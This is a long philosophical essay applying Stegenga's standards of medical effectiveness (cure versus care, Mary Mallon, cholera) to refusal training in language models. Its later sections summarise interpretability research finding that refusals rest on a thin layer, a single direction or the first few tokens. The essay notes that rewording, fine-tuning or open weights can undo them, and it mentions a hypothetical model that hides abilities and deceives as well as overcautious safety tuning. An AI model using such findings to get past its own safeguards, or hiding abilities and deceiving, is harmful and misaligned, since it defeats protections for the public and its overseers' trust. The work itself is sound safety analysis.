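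Normativists put that judgement first. Rachel Cooper defines a disease as a state that is bad to have, that makes the person unlucky, and that doctors could potentially treat. Critics often complain that this view makes disease a matter of fashion. In 1851 an American physician claimed that slaves who tried to escape had an illness he named drapetomania. Marc Ereshefsky objects that a normativist can say only that our values differ from that physician's. Stegenga defends normativists by arguing that they can also say our values are better.

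He thinks poverty is a more serious problem for them. It is bad and unlucky, but "There can be no penicillin for poverty", because what is wrong lies in society and not in the poor person's body. Cooper can exclude it by her third condition, that a disease must be medically treatable. But Stegenga's morning drowsiness is also bad and unlucky, and coffee treats it, yet he doesn't think it is a disease. The third condition also can't help define effectiveness, because a state is medically treatable only if there could be an effective medical intervention for it, so the definition would be circular.

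Cooper also argues against requiring a causal basis. Irrational phobias might look exactly like reasonable fears to a neuroscientist, in which case nothing would be wrong with the patient's brain. Stegenga replies that today's neuroscience may be too crude to detect the difference, and that anyone who thinks the mind is physical should expect there to be one. He adds that most research psychiatrists assume that mental disorders involve some brain dysfunction. These replies are not fully convincing. If the mind is physical, a phobia must have some basis in the brain, but so must a reasonable fear, and it doesn't follow that either basis is faulty. The psychiatrists' assumption is also weak evidence that such dysfunction exists. Stegenga's requirement is better supported for diabetes and infections than for mental illness.

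Ereshefsky would rather drop the word "disease". He proposes that doctors describe a patient's physical or psychological state and then say separately whether it is good or bad. Instead of "type 1 diabetes", they would describe the destruction of the insulin-producing cells and the resulting rise in blood sugar, and add that this is bad. Stegenga sees little difference between this proposal and his own view, which has the same two elements. He keeps the word because insurers and governments use it to decide what to pay for, and because it helps separate treatment from enhancement.

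The two views can still disagree about a particular drug. Some critics of psychiatry argue that most depression is a normal response to a hard life and involves no biological dysfunction. Suppose they are right, but antidepressants still lift the mood of people with this kind of depression. An eliminativist could say that the drugs are effective because they improve a state that people dislike. On the hybrid account, they are not effective medical interventions in these cases because there is no disease for them to target. Stegenga allows that people might still have reasons to take them, much as they have reasons to drink coffee or wine.

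### What the hybrid account implies for particular treatments

Antibiotics interfere with bacterial reproduction, so they act on the causal basis of the infection, and when they clear the infection they also end the harm. Pain relievers act only on the harm. Both are effective on the hybrid account.

Stegenga says in one passage that insulin injections target the constitutive causal basis of diabetes, and in another that they act on what causes the symptoms without curing the disease or eliminating its basis. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the basis includes both the damage to the pancreas and the resulting shortage of insulin. Injections temporarily make up the shortage but don't repair the damage. "Acting on the causal basis" can therefore mean anything from permanently repairing a fault to compensating for it day by day.

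A treatment can change something in the body and still fail. Some drugs reliably lower cholesterol, for example, but patients need them to prevent heart disease. Stegenga argues that lowering cholesterol doesn't amount to treating heart disease, because the causal basis of the disease is far more complicated than high cholesterol. Many people with high cholesterol would never have had symptoms, so they bear the drug's cost and side effects without benefiting from it. He cites a 2003 review that found only a small benefit for men who had not already had heart disease.

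This example looks weaker than it did in 2015. In *Preventive and curative medical interventions* (2022), Fuller cites a 2020 consensus statement from the European Atherosclerosis Society. According to its title, low-density lipoproteins, which carry much of the cholesterol in the blood, cause disease of the heart and arteries. If so, lowering them acts on a cause of the disease, though perhaps not the only one. But Stegenga's general point doesn't depend on cholesterol. Some drugs for multiple sclerosis reduce the white lesions that doctors use as a sign of the disease, but have little long-term effect on patients' symptoms.

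In the most extreme case, dropping a nuclear bomb on a cancer patient would eliminate the causal basis of the cancer, but nobody would call it an effective treatment. Stegenga excludes it by requiring an effective intervention to improve the person's health as well as target the disease. The two standards are therefore less symmetrical than they first appear, because changing the causal basis is one way for a treatment to work but is never sufficient if the patient ends up worse off.

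Real treatments raise the same issue in milder forms, and Stegenga does not explain what it means to improve someone's health overall. In *An account of medical treatment, with a preliminary account of medical conditions*, Tresker (2023) recalls a meeting at which a distinguished oncologist called a cancer drug poison in front of the company that made it. In clinical studies the drug had extended median survival by one month, with intolerable side effects. The company regarded the extra month as proof that the drug was effective.

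### Cure, care and Krueger's objection

Stegenga distinguishes cure, which acts on the causal basis of a disease, from care, which acts on the harm. He thinks cure is the more fundamental aim of medicine, because curing people usually relieves their suffering too, while relieving their suffering doesn't usually cure them. But care is still a success, not a failed attempt at cure, because harm is part of what makes something a disease.

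Not everyone uses the words this way. Ncube (2026), in *Cure as medicine's constitutive aim*, draws on Stegenga's distinction to defend the view that medicine is defined by its aim of healing, even when it fails to heal. Ncube also quotes the philosopher Alex Broadbent, who is willing to call anything, including a painkiller, a cure if it is reasonably good at relieving the ill effects of a disease. Broadbent's definition leaves little contrast between cure and care, so neither can be ranked above the other.

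James Krueger objected to Stegenga's account in a 2017 chapter, *Ebola and the Rhetoric of Medicine*, which Fuller summarises. Krueger's example is cholera, a bacterial infection of the gut. Antibiotics act on its constitutive basis, so on Stegenga's account they are the cure. Oral rehydration, which means drinking water with sugar and salts, does nothing to the bacteria, yet it may prevent more deaths.

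Cholera toxin makes the bowel release large quantities of sodium and potassium, and the patient loses a dangerous amount of fluid. Daly and DuPont (2008) explain that the bowel can still absorb large volumes of water and that glucose helps it absorb sodium, which is why oral rehydration solution contains sugar. According to GPnotebook's *Treatment of cholera*, a reference page for doctors, more than 70 per cent of people with severe cholera may die without treatment, and proper rehydration can reduce this to less than 0.2 per cent. Bradol and Vidal, writing for a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières, put the death rate at 50 per cent of untreated cases with symptoms. Rehydration is the main treatment, and doctors may add antibiotics to help clear the infection and shorten the illness.

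Krueger instead proposes to define a curative intervention as one that can reduce patient mortality on its own, though he accepts that this definition has limited application. Fuller finds neither the objection nor the definition compelling. A cure doesn't have to reduce mortality, because an antibiotic that clears strep throat is a textbook example of a cure even though few people would die of the infection without treatment.

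Fuller's reply successfully defends the ordinary meaning of "cure", but it is less help to a doctor in an epidemic who can provide only one of the two treatments and should obviously choose rehydration. Stegenga could agree with that choice, since rehydration greatly reduces the harm of cholera and is therefore highly effective on his account. He never says that cures save more lives than care does. But the example shows that his reason for ranking cure first has exceptions. Curing the infection brings little relief if the patient dies of dehydration before the antibiotic has worked. Care can also make recovery possible, since patients who survive cholera may get better on their own in four to six days.

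How gentle a treatment is has little to do with whether it targets the harm or the causal basis of a disease, so it would also be wrong to assume that treatments aimed at harm are safer. In *Medical Nihilism*, Stegenga recommends what he calls gentle medicine, which ranges from painkillers to lifestyle changes, and associates it with acting on harm. Drouet and colleagues reply that painkillers have led to addiction, and that social measures such as ensuring people have enough food can act on the causal basis of disease.

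### Working somewhere, generally and for us

A treatment that meets either standard in a clinical trial may still fail elsewhere. Nancy Cartwright distinguished three kinds of claim in social policy, and Stegenga adapts her distinction to medicine.

- The treatment works somewhere: it acted on the causal basis or the harm for a group of people in a particular experiment.
- The treatment works generally: it does so for some class of patients in varied settings.
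- The treatment works for us: it will do so for this particular patient.

Each claim on the list is harder to support than the one before. A good randomised trial may be enough to show that a drug worked somewhere. Some medical researchers think we can then assume that it works widely unless there is a compelling reason to doubt it, but Stegenga thinks this standard is too lax. To show that the drug will work for a particular patient, a doctor needs evidence that it works generally and that nothing about this patient will prevent it from working. This last claim is the one patients care about, and Stegenga thinks it is the one that matters for effectiveness.

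The reason a drug fails in a particular patient may be obvious, as when a woman takes one for male impotence, or more subtle. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too, so a particular woman might avoid a clot by taking them. A statin may lower a patient's cholesterol and still not prevent a heart attack, because heart attacks have many causes.

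In cholera treatment, the setting can matter as much as the patient. Daly and DuPont report that careful clinical trials proved oral rehydration reduces infant deaths from dehydration. Yet Bradol and Vidal observe that mortality remains high in countries whose health systems don't mobilise during an epidemic. The rehydration solution works just as well there, but it doesn't reach enough of the people who need it.

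### Alternatives from Fuller and Tresker

Fuller defines an intervention as preventive or curative if it makes a medical condition less probable in an actual population than it would have been without the intervention. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with an infection still have it a week after starting a drug, and that 400 would still have had it without the drug. The drug is curative by this definition because it lowered the probability of the condition from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. These figures don't show how the benefit is spread among individual patients, and Fuller makes no assumption about that.

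On this account, an intervention commonly lowers the probability by disrupting either the process that produces the condition or the process that constitutes it, so prevention and cure are very similar. Fuller notes that Broadbent likewise thinks they have the same result, the absence of the disease, and differ mainly in when someone intervenes. Stegenga leaves out prevention because he restricts his paper to treatments for existing disease.

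Fuller's definition is stricter than Stegenga's test in one respect. A painkiller doesn't make arthritis any less probable, so it is not a cure for arthritis, although the definition allows us to value it for other reasons. Whether a treatment counts as a cure also depends on which condition we name. Rehydration doesn't make it less probable that someone has cholera, but it does make it less probable that they are dehydrated, and dehydration is surely a medical condition too. The same drink can therefore cure dehydration while leaving cholera untreated. This weakens Krueger's example somewhat, because it no longer has to be a comparison between a cure and something less than a cure.

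Tresker gives three conditions for an intervention to count as a medical treatment. It must be possible to describe it well enough to standardise it and distinguish it from other interventions, it must target a specific medical condition, and it must have some possibility of being effective. It doesn't have to actually be effective. Bloodletting was a treatment, though usually a useless or harmful one, and if only effective interventions counted as treatments, we couldn't know whether something was a treatment until it had been tested. On Stegenga's view, by contrast, an intervention that could not conceptually be effective, because it doesn't target a disease, is not a treatment. Tresker attributes this view to Stegenga and reports that Stegenga confirmed it.

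Tresker also allows treatments for conditions that are not diseases, such as the pain of teething or menstruation. A bicycle helmet prevents head injuries but treats nothing, since the rider doesn't yet have a condition. Tresker leaves open whether a statin treats someone at high risk of a heart attack. It seems natural to say that it does, but he finds no principled way to decide which risks are medical conditions.

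His first condition matters because the same substance can belong to different treatments. In one study, morphine relieved pain significantly better when patients knew they were receiving it than when doctors gave it without telling them. Homeopathic remedies have no plausible way of helping an unconscious patient, but a sympathetic practitioner who gives one to a conscious patient may do some good through the placebo effect. Anyone who says a treatment works therefore has to specify what the treatment includes.

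Anyone who calls a drug an effective treatment has to say what it is supposed to achieve. Tresker's example is the sulfonylureas, a group of diabetes drugs that are treatments for lowering blood sugar but not for regenerating the pancreatic cells that make insulin.

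## Applying the medical standards to a language model

Stegenga wrote about drugs and patients, and nobody seems to have published an application of his test to refusal training, so the one that follows is our own. The first difficulty is that his test needs a disease, and it isn't obvious what a language model's disease would be. In the story of the chemistry model, the harm is clearly that someone follows the model's instructions and poisons people, but the disease could be the model's dangerous capability, its propensity to use that capability when a stranger asks, or the combination of the two.

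### Three candidates for the disease

Suppose the disease is the capability. Its constitutive causal basis is then whatever in the weights lets the model write accurate instructions, and its origin is the patents, textbooks and papers in the pretraining collection. Once a model has learned from those documents, deleting them does nothing to it, just as treating the origin of a liver disease comes too late once the liver has failed. The developer has to train a new model. Refusal training fails the causal-basis standard if it leaves the knowledge in place, which has to be tested by experiments on the inside of models. If it does, refusal training is like a painkiller, in that it may suppress the harmful behaviour very well without removing the capability.

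If the disease is the propensity to help anyone who asks, refusal training does much better. The causal basis is then whatever makes the model attempt the recipe when a poisoner asks for it, and refusal training acts directly on that response. It might change the process that led the model to comply, or leave that process alone and add a stronger one that overrides it. Stegenga would probably accept either, since he counts insulin as acting on the causal basis of diabetes even though the pancreas stays damaged. Reliability is a bigger worry, since supervised fine-tuning left Gemma 2 with some of its propensity to help.

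A model's propensity to help poisoners is an odd thing to call a disease, because it is hardly separate from the model's general helpfulness. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, including users who want to poison someone. The model doesn't distinguish these requests from others, so treatment has to add that distinction, whereas an antibiotic removes bacteria.

The last possibility is that the disease consists of the capability and the propensity together, since a model provides a recipe only if it both can and will write one. Refusal training changes one of the two parts of this causal basis, so by Stegenga's reasoning it goes some way towards ending the disease. But he judges cholesterol drugs less favourably, and a critic could say that changing only the propensity is like lowering cholesterol. In his examples, insulin reliably affects the patient's symptoms, unlike those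 drugs. Partly meeting the standard is therefore worth a lot if the refusals hold, but much less if users can get round them by rewording the request.

The table applies the causal-basis standard to three of the developer's four remedies. It leaves out unlearning because its methods differ too much for a single verdict.

| What counts as the disease | Output filter | Refusal training | Retraining on filtered data |
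|---|---|---|---|
| The capability | Fails | Fails, if the knowledge survives | Passes |
| The propensity to use it | Fails | Passes, as far as the refusals are reliable | Fails |
| Both together | Fails | Passes in part | Passes in part |

Retraining on filtered data leaves the model without the knowledge to make the weapon, but it doesn't remove the propensity to help someone make it. The retrained model may still assist a poisoner who pastes in the missing chapter of a textbook.

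Whether refusal training counts as a cure therefore depends on how someone described the problem beforehand. Medicine has the same difficulty, since one drink can cure dehydration and leave cholera untreated, but a doctor can name both conditions, while a developer has a stake in which description is used. Refusal training sounds like a cure if the problem was "our model complied with dangerous requests", but like pain relief if it was "our model knows how to make nerve agents". Tresker's requirement that a treatment target a specific medical condition gives some protection if developers must name the target before they report success.

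How people will use the model also gives a reason to describe the problem as either its propensity or its capability. It is reasonable to treat the propensity as the problem when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because its customers can't retrain the model. Anyone who can download the weights can change the propensity themselves, so a developer who releases them is giving people the capability.

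### No malfunction and no natural state of health

A pancreas that makes no insulin is failing at its function, but a model that writes an accurate recipe for a dangerous chemical is doing very well at what pretraining rewarded. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse defends his naturalist view against Jerome Wakefield, who wants to add a harm clause and offers ten examples of dysfunctions that he thinks are harmless and therefore not disorders. The capability for dangerous chemistry is the reverse case, harm without dysfunction, and neither would call it a disorder. Strictly speaking, Stegenga wouldn't either, since he also describes the causal basis of a disease as a mechanism that fails to work with typical efficiency. Taken literally, his account implies that no treatment for the capability could be effective, because there is no disease to treat.

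Contraception may be a better comparison. Stegenga sets it aside, along with vaccination and screening, because its purpose isn't to treat disease. The contraceptive pill stops a healthy function from having an unwanted result, while sterilisation ends the function. People choose between them based on how reliable each is and whether they might want children later. They don't regard the pill as a failed sterilisation. If refusal training is like the pill, we can still ask whether the capability remains, but we can no longer presume that a treatment ought to remove it.

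Because a language model has no natural state of health, it is hard to say what would count as a malfunction. Boorse compares a patient with others of the same species, sex and age, and a model has none of these. What is normal for a model therefore depends on which models it is compared with. Knowing chemistry and continuing a document about poisons are normal among base models trained on internet text, but writing the recipe is abnormal among commercial chatbots. Stegenga thinks that social values help to settle such choices in medicine. He would call a deficiency that causes erectile dysfunction a disease in a young man but not in a man in his seventies, when it has become typical. For a language model, the choice has to rest almost entirely on values.

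*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a catalogue of AI disorders modelled on psychiatric manuals, fills the gap by assuming a baseline of "normative machine coherence", which a model has if it reliably keeps to its intended goals, operating limits and ethical constraints. Health then depends largely on what the designer intended. Without an independent standard for the ethical constraints, a model that a terrorist group built to write instructions for making weapons could count as healthy.

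### Knowledge with harmless uses

Penicillin is a convenient treatment partly because the patient doesn't need the bacteria it kills. The chemistry that helps a model describe a nerve agent also helps it explain pesticides or advise a doctor treating a poisoned farm worker. Removing all of that knowledge would impair these useful abilities too, a drawback that clearing an infection usually doesn't have.

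Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, raised the related worry that removing a series of harmful experiences from an AI agent's memory might produce behaviour even worse than the original problem. They wrote before today's chatbots existed, and were thinking mainly about agents that learn from rewards and hypothetical future systems with human-like general intelligence. They wanted treatments that correct the misbehaviour and preserve the useful traits the agent has learned. They reported no experiments, so their warning is only a reason for caution.

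Overwriting every weight with zeros would be like Stegenga's bomb, since it would remove the dangerous capability along with everything else. A model's usefulness is probably the nearest equivalent of a patient's overall health. Refusal training has an advantage in preserving usefulness, which the causal-basis standard alone doesn't take into account. But suppression can also reduce usefulness, as a model that refuses school arithmetic shows.

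### The healthy carrier

The most serious difference between a model and a patient is that the model doesn't suffer. Stegenga specifies that a disease's harm means harm to the people who have it. The chemistry model's recipes don't harm the model itself, so on a strict reading the harm-based standard doesn't apply to it.

Medicine deals with people whose condition is dangerous mainly to others. *Invisible epidemics*, an article on the ethics of infection without symptoms, recounts how the microbiologist Robert Koch first expected to find a disease's microbe in everyone who had the disease and in no healthy person. He then found healthy people who carried and could spread cholera, typhoid and malaria. The most famous carrier was Mary Mallon, a New York cook who showed no signs of typhoid but passed it to many people, several of whom died.

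Health authorities today could protect the customers of a cook like Mallon in several ways, which correspond roughly to the options for the chemistry model.

- An inspector tests every dish before it leaves the kitchen and throws away the contaminated ones, as an output filter does.
- The cook learns to turn down any job that involves food, which is the equivalent of refusal training.
- Antibiotics clear the bacteria from her body, as successful removal would clear the capability from the model.
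- The restaurant replaces her with someone who never had typhoid, much as the developer replaces the model with one trained on filtered data.

All four measures protect the customers if they work, but only the antibiotics cure the cook. Hiring a different cook leaves the first one infected. Similarly, retraining a model from scratch doesn't cure the original, and any copies still in use are as dangerous as before.

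On the hybrid account, the cook isn't ill, because the infection does her no harm. It follows that the antibiotics that cleared her infection are not an effective medical intervention, which is a strange result. One way to avoid it is to count harm to other people. Behzadan and colleagues point to a precedent in psychology, where danger to oneself or to society is one of four signs of a disorder, along with deviance, distress and dysfunction. But if harm to others counts, then locking the cook in her house is an effective treatment for her, since it reduces the harm her infection does. It seems more natural to say that locking her in protects the public but doesn't treat her. Refusal training would then also be a public-health measure, though an unusual one because it works by changing the carrier.

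The choice between isolating and curing a human carrier depends partly on what we owe the carrier. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* notes that people often carry resistant bacteria for years without symptoms, so restrictions on their movement or work can become a heavy burden, and being known as a carrier brings stigma. A cure would free them from both. If a language model has no interests of its own, we don't owe it a cure, and the choice depends on how well each option protects people and how it affects the model's usefulness. Perfectly suppressing a harmful behaviour would protect people as well as removing the capability would, and it would leave the model more useful if removal damaged its other abilities.

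Isolation is seldom perfect, though. The cook who agreed to stay out of kitchens might run short of money and take a job under another name, so someone has to keep checking on her. With an open-weight model, anyone could download a copy and undo the suppression. *Implications of asymptomatic carriers for infectious disease transmission and control* observes that carriers go largely undetected and can undermine efforts to control a disease. Tests that only count a model's refusals can miss a remaining capability, just as a doctor who looks only for fever can miss a carrier.

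Some infections are held in check from inside the body, which is closer to what happens when a model refuses. *The germ theory revisited* gives the example of *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that can live in the gut and normally causes no illness. Antibiotics can thin out the other gut microbes and allow it to cause disease. A developer who adapts a refusal-trained model for an unrelated job takes a similar risk, because the new training may weaken the refusals. Removing the capability avoids this risk, just as antibiotics can't release *Clostridium difficile* in a gut that contains none. This is a good reason to prefer removal when many people will use or adapt the model, whether or not we call a carrier of the bacterium ill.

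### Prevention or treatment

Perhaps we should say that refusal training prevents poisonings, rather than ask whether it treats the model. *Alzheimer's "Prevention" vs. "Risk Reduction"* describes three categories of prevention used by the World Health Organization. Primary prevention avoids a disease before it occurs, secondary prevention screens for it before symptoms appear, and tertiary prevention treats an existing disease to limit complications and disability.

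The type of prevention that refusal training provides depends on what counts as the condition. If the condition is the model's capability, filtering the training data is primary prevention because it stops the capability from forming. Testing the model for dangerous knowledge before release is screening, which is part of secondary prevention. Refusal training is tertiary prevention, a kind of treatment, because it comes after the capability has formed and is meant to limit the consequences. If the condition is poisoning, the patients are people, and refusal training is primary prevention because it happens before anyone is exposed to the poison.

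Most of the difficulties with the analogy disappear if the patients are people rather than the model. Poisoning is a malfunction, it harms the person who has it, and doctors know what a healthy person is like. Stegenga doesn't apply his two standards to prevention, but Fuller's account covers it. Refusal training is preventive if it makes poisoning less likely, which it would do by interrupting the process that leads from a malicious request to a victim. Whether it lowers the likelihood depends on things outside the model, such as how easily the poisoner could have found the recipe elsewhere.

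A developer can prevent harm in this way without understanding how a network stores knowledge of chemistry. *Towards a more comprehensive approach for a total economic assessment of vaccines* cites London's cholera epidemics in the 1850s, when isolation measures limited the disease although its cause was not well known. But those measures left the cause in place, and a locked chemical store also prevents poisonings without fixing any model. "Prevention" describes the purpose of refusal training well, but using the term doesn't settle whether the training has changed what the model can do.

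### Medical frameworks for AI

Several groups have gone beyond borrowing two standards and proposed whole systems of medicine for AI. They disagree about how literally to take the comparison, and none has settled how treating a symptom differs from treating its cause in a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

Behzadan and colleagues suggested two kinds of treatment in 2018. Correctional training, which they compared to behavioural therapy, gives the agent new experiences in a controlled environment to make up for harmful ones. The other manipulates the agent's reward signals from outside, as antidepressants and antipsychotics act on brain chemistry. Refusal training has elements of both because it supplies corrective examples and often uses rewards. Under this medical comparison, both kinds count as treatment even though neither has to remove anything.

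*Psychopathia Machinalis* puts more weight on causes. It describes 32 dysfunctions and gives a hypothetical case in which one leads to another. A system wrongly connects its own safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions, becomes averse to those questions, hides its ability to answer them, and finally sees its deception as justified. Ordinary debugging might catch only the last step, whereas a diagnosis could trace the problem to the original mistake. The framework also treats excessive caution as a disorder, "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome", which overly aggressive safety tuning can cause.

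In a small trial of the categories, 12 people chose between three possible diagnoses for each of 20 real incidents. On average, they agreed with the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that people can apply the labels fairly consistently. A treatment aimed at causes would also need incidents with the same label to have the same cause, which the trial doesn't show.

Kato, Komura and colleagues (2025), in *Medicine for artificial intelligence*, define a disease as "a classifiable AI anomaly or aberrant behavior" and treatment as mitigating or correcting anomalies, for example through retraining, better data or guardrails. If the disease is the behaviour, stopping the behaviour cures it, and there is no difference between suppression and removal. In practice, though, they want to go beyond behaviour and distinguish false statements caused by a lack of training data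 from those caused by how the model selects words, because the two need different remedies. They also admit that the entries for some of the 45 disorders in their prototype manual don't yet separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria. They drafted the manual with help from language models, and no panel of experts has agreed on it.

In *Model Medicine*, Jihoon Jeong (2026), a medical doctor at a South Korean engineering institute, argues that medicine and the study of AI models share a structure and are not merely analogous, because both deal with complex systems whose internal states nobody can observe directly. He calls a model's weights its Core and its instructions and surroundings its Shells. In his terms, changing a prompt is Shell Therapy and full fine-tuning is Core Therapy, which he likens to chemotherapy because it affects the whole system. He classes filtering training data as preventive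 medicine. He calls this part of his framework "entirely theoretical".

In the companion paper *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) argues for classifying disorders by mechanism, since two models can show the same symptom for different reasons. Jeong calls Shell Therapy alone "palliative at best" for a condition in the Core. That fairly describes an output filter, if we count the filter as part of the model's surroundings. But refusal training changes the weights, so it counts as Core Therapy whether it erases the model's knowledge of chemistry or only hides it. Jeong's two categories therefore don't distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it within the Core.

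His featured experiment does show why behaviour is poor evidence about the Core. Without any change to the weights, instructions could override a model's default cooperative behaviour, strongly in a game about trust but hardly at all in chess. This experiment is the only controlled one of its rank among the paper's 20 cases, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

Jeong's most useful idea for our purposes is his distinction between a disorder and a vulnerability, which he drew after correcting his own diagnosis. In a simulated economy, a small Mistral model survived 95 per cent of the time with one assigned persona and 15 per cent with another. He first diagnosed a disorder, then decided that a stress test could establish only a trait with a vulnerability. In his revised scheme, a confirmed disorder requires impairment and harm in unrestricted use. A dangerous capability that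 appears only in tests before release would therefore be a vulnerability, which seems right as a description. But it would be reckless to wait for a confirmed disorder before acting, because that could mean waiting for a chemical attack.

### Whether the analogy misleads

A model can be dangerous even when nothing is wrong with it, though medical language can suggest otherwise. A body often recovers once a doctor has treated the cause of an illness because it has a healthy state to return to, whereas a model has only the state that its training produced. The usual example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could be stable, coherent and free of malfunction, and still be disastrous because it would use up everything people need. Misuse is another example, since a model that works flawlessly is more useful to a poisoner than one that makes mistakes.

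The word "disease" also biases the discussion towards removal. It suggests that a responsible developer would want the capability gone, and makes suppression sound second best even when removal would destroy useful knowledge. Calling refusal training a "therapy" has the opposite bias, because it makes the training sound as credible as treatments that have gone through clinical trials.

These are good reasons not to call a dangerous capability a disease, but we can apply both standards without using the word. Ereshefsky's proposal to describe a state and then evaluate it separately suits language models better than Stegenga's own account does. We could say that the chemistry model's weights hold enough knowledge to write an accurate recipe, that the model declines nearly every request for one, and that this state is bad to the extent that someone who wants to hurt people can get past the refusals.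 Stegenga's point about insurers doesn't apply to language models, and without the word "disease" we can judge the capability, the propensity and the harm separately.

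## What refusal training changes inside a model

We need to know which causes refusal training alters to judge it by the causal-basis standard. For the chemistry model to give a poisoner a usable recipe, the network has to represent what the user is asking for, start an answer instead of a refusal, and draw on what it learned about toxic compounds. Refusal training could interfere with any of these steps. Researchers can find out which in open-weight models, because they can read and alter every number the network computes.

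### Early evidence for a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes a skill, slightly transforms it or strengthens a different one. They used small networks whose skills they had chosen, so they knew exactly which skills each network had before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they taught a network mainly to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the network could succeed by counting the *a*s and adding one.

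Fine-tuning seems to have made a small addition to the network that suppressed its ability to count *a* but left that ability in place. The fine-tuned network was bad at counting *a*, but deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons (the simple processing units) restored the skill and made the network worse at its new one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. They also trained small language models to write children's stories, then to avoid plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12 per cent of its stories. After 30 steps of retraining, it did so in 56 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a model that started at the same level but had seen no twists in pretraining.

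Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper. In a related network, fine-tuning on strings without the shortcut, with faster changes to the weights, altered how the network counted. But developers usually change the weights slowly, which makes a wrapper more likely.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They made it less toxic using preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed. In every part of the network, the old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

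To see how such a small change could have such a large effect, we need one formula. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which seems to store much of what the model knows. The MLP's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the internal activity that reaches the block, a long list of numbers. Each neuron i has two lists of weights, a key k_i and a value v_i. The function σ converts the match between x and k_i into a strength, and the better the match, the more of v_i the neuron adds to the model's activity. Lee and colleagues found values that make swear words and insults more likely. Training left these values and their keys almost unchanged, but it shifted x so that it matched those keys less well, and the neurons that promote toxicity fired less.

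In Jain and colleagues' networks, the change was confined to a few neurons. In GPT-2 it was spread thinly over many, which Lee and colleagues suspect is because preference optimisation penalises departures from the original model. Both results favour suppression over removal, but the behaviours studied, counting letters and swearing, require little knowledge. The results may not extend to capabilities that require much more, such as planning a chemical synthesis.

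### One direction and a few words

Researchers often treat a model's internal activity as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction can correspond to a concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They took the difference between a model's average activity on harmful instructions and its average activity on harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction on which refusal depended. When they added this direction to a model's activity during a harmless request, the model refused. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

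This makes refusal look separate from what the model knows, but Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction means. It could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, in which case it would affect how the model classifies a request as well as how it responds. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had stopped it from refusing.

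Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, measuring how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

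The reason is easy to see if we write the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x as a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, but the model is just as likely as before to complete it once the first token is in place.

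Qi and colleagues also showed that a few opening words can sharply reduce harmful replies without any safety training. When they made the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that people who start by declining rarely go on to help. Refusal training can therefore prevent many harmful replies by making such openings more likely, without changing the model's knowledge of chemistry.

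### Activation patching and three ways to teach refusal

These results left open whether the mechanism depends on how a model learned to refuse. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues examined the internals of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 after refusal training. They had trained separate versions of each model with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and fine-tuning on written reasoning. The two kinds of fine-tuning used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference optimisation needs paired answers, so they built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, which means the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

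They measured which parts of each model cause refusal with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another.

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and record its activity. Record also a score L, which is how much the model favours the likeliest refusing token over the likeliest complying one.
2. Do the same with a matching harmless prompt.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace the activity at one layer with the activity recorded there in the harmless run. Let the rest of the network carry on from that point, and record L again.

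The causal effect of the layer is then

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose L is 4 for the harmful prompt, −6 for the harmless one and −1 after the swap. The effect is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4), or 0.5, so changing this one layer moves the model halfway from refusing to complying. A value of 1 would mean the swap moved it all the way, and 0 would mean the swap had no effect. A negative value means the swap made refusal more likely, so what it replaced had been suppressing refusal.

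Nguyen and colleagues did this for 256 pairs of prompts. They first patched whole layers and picked the five with the largest effects. In those layers, they used attribution patching, a faster approximation, to find the most promising attention heads. The approximation sometimes makes a part that promotes refusal look like one that suppresses it, so they then patched the leading heads and the MLPs individually to measure their effects exactly.

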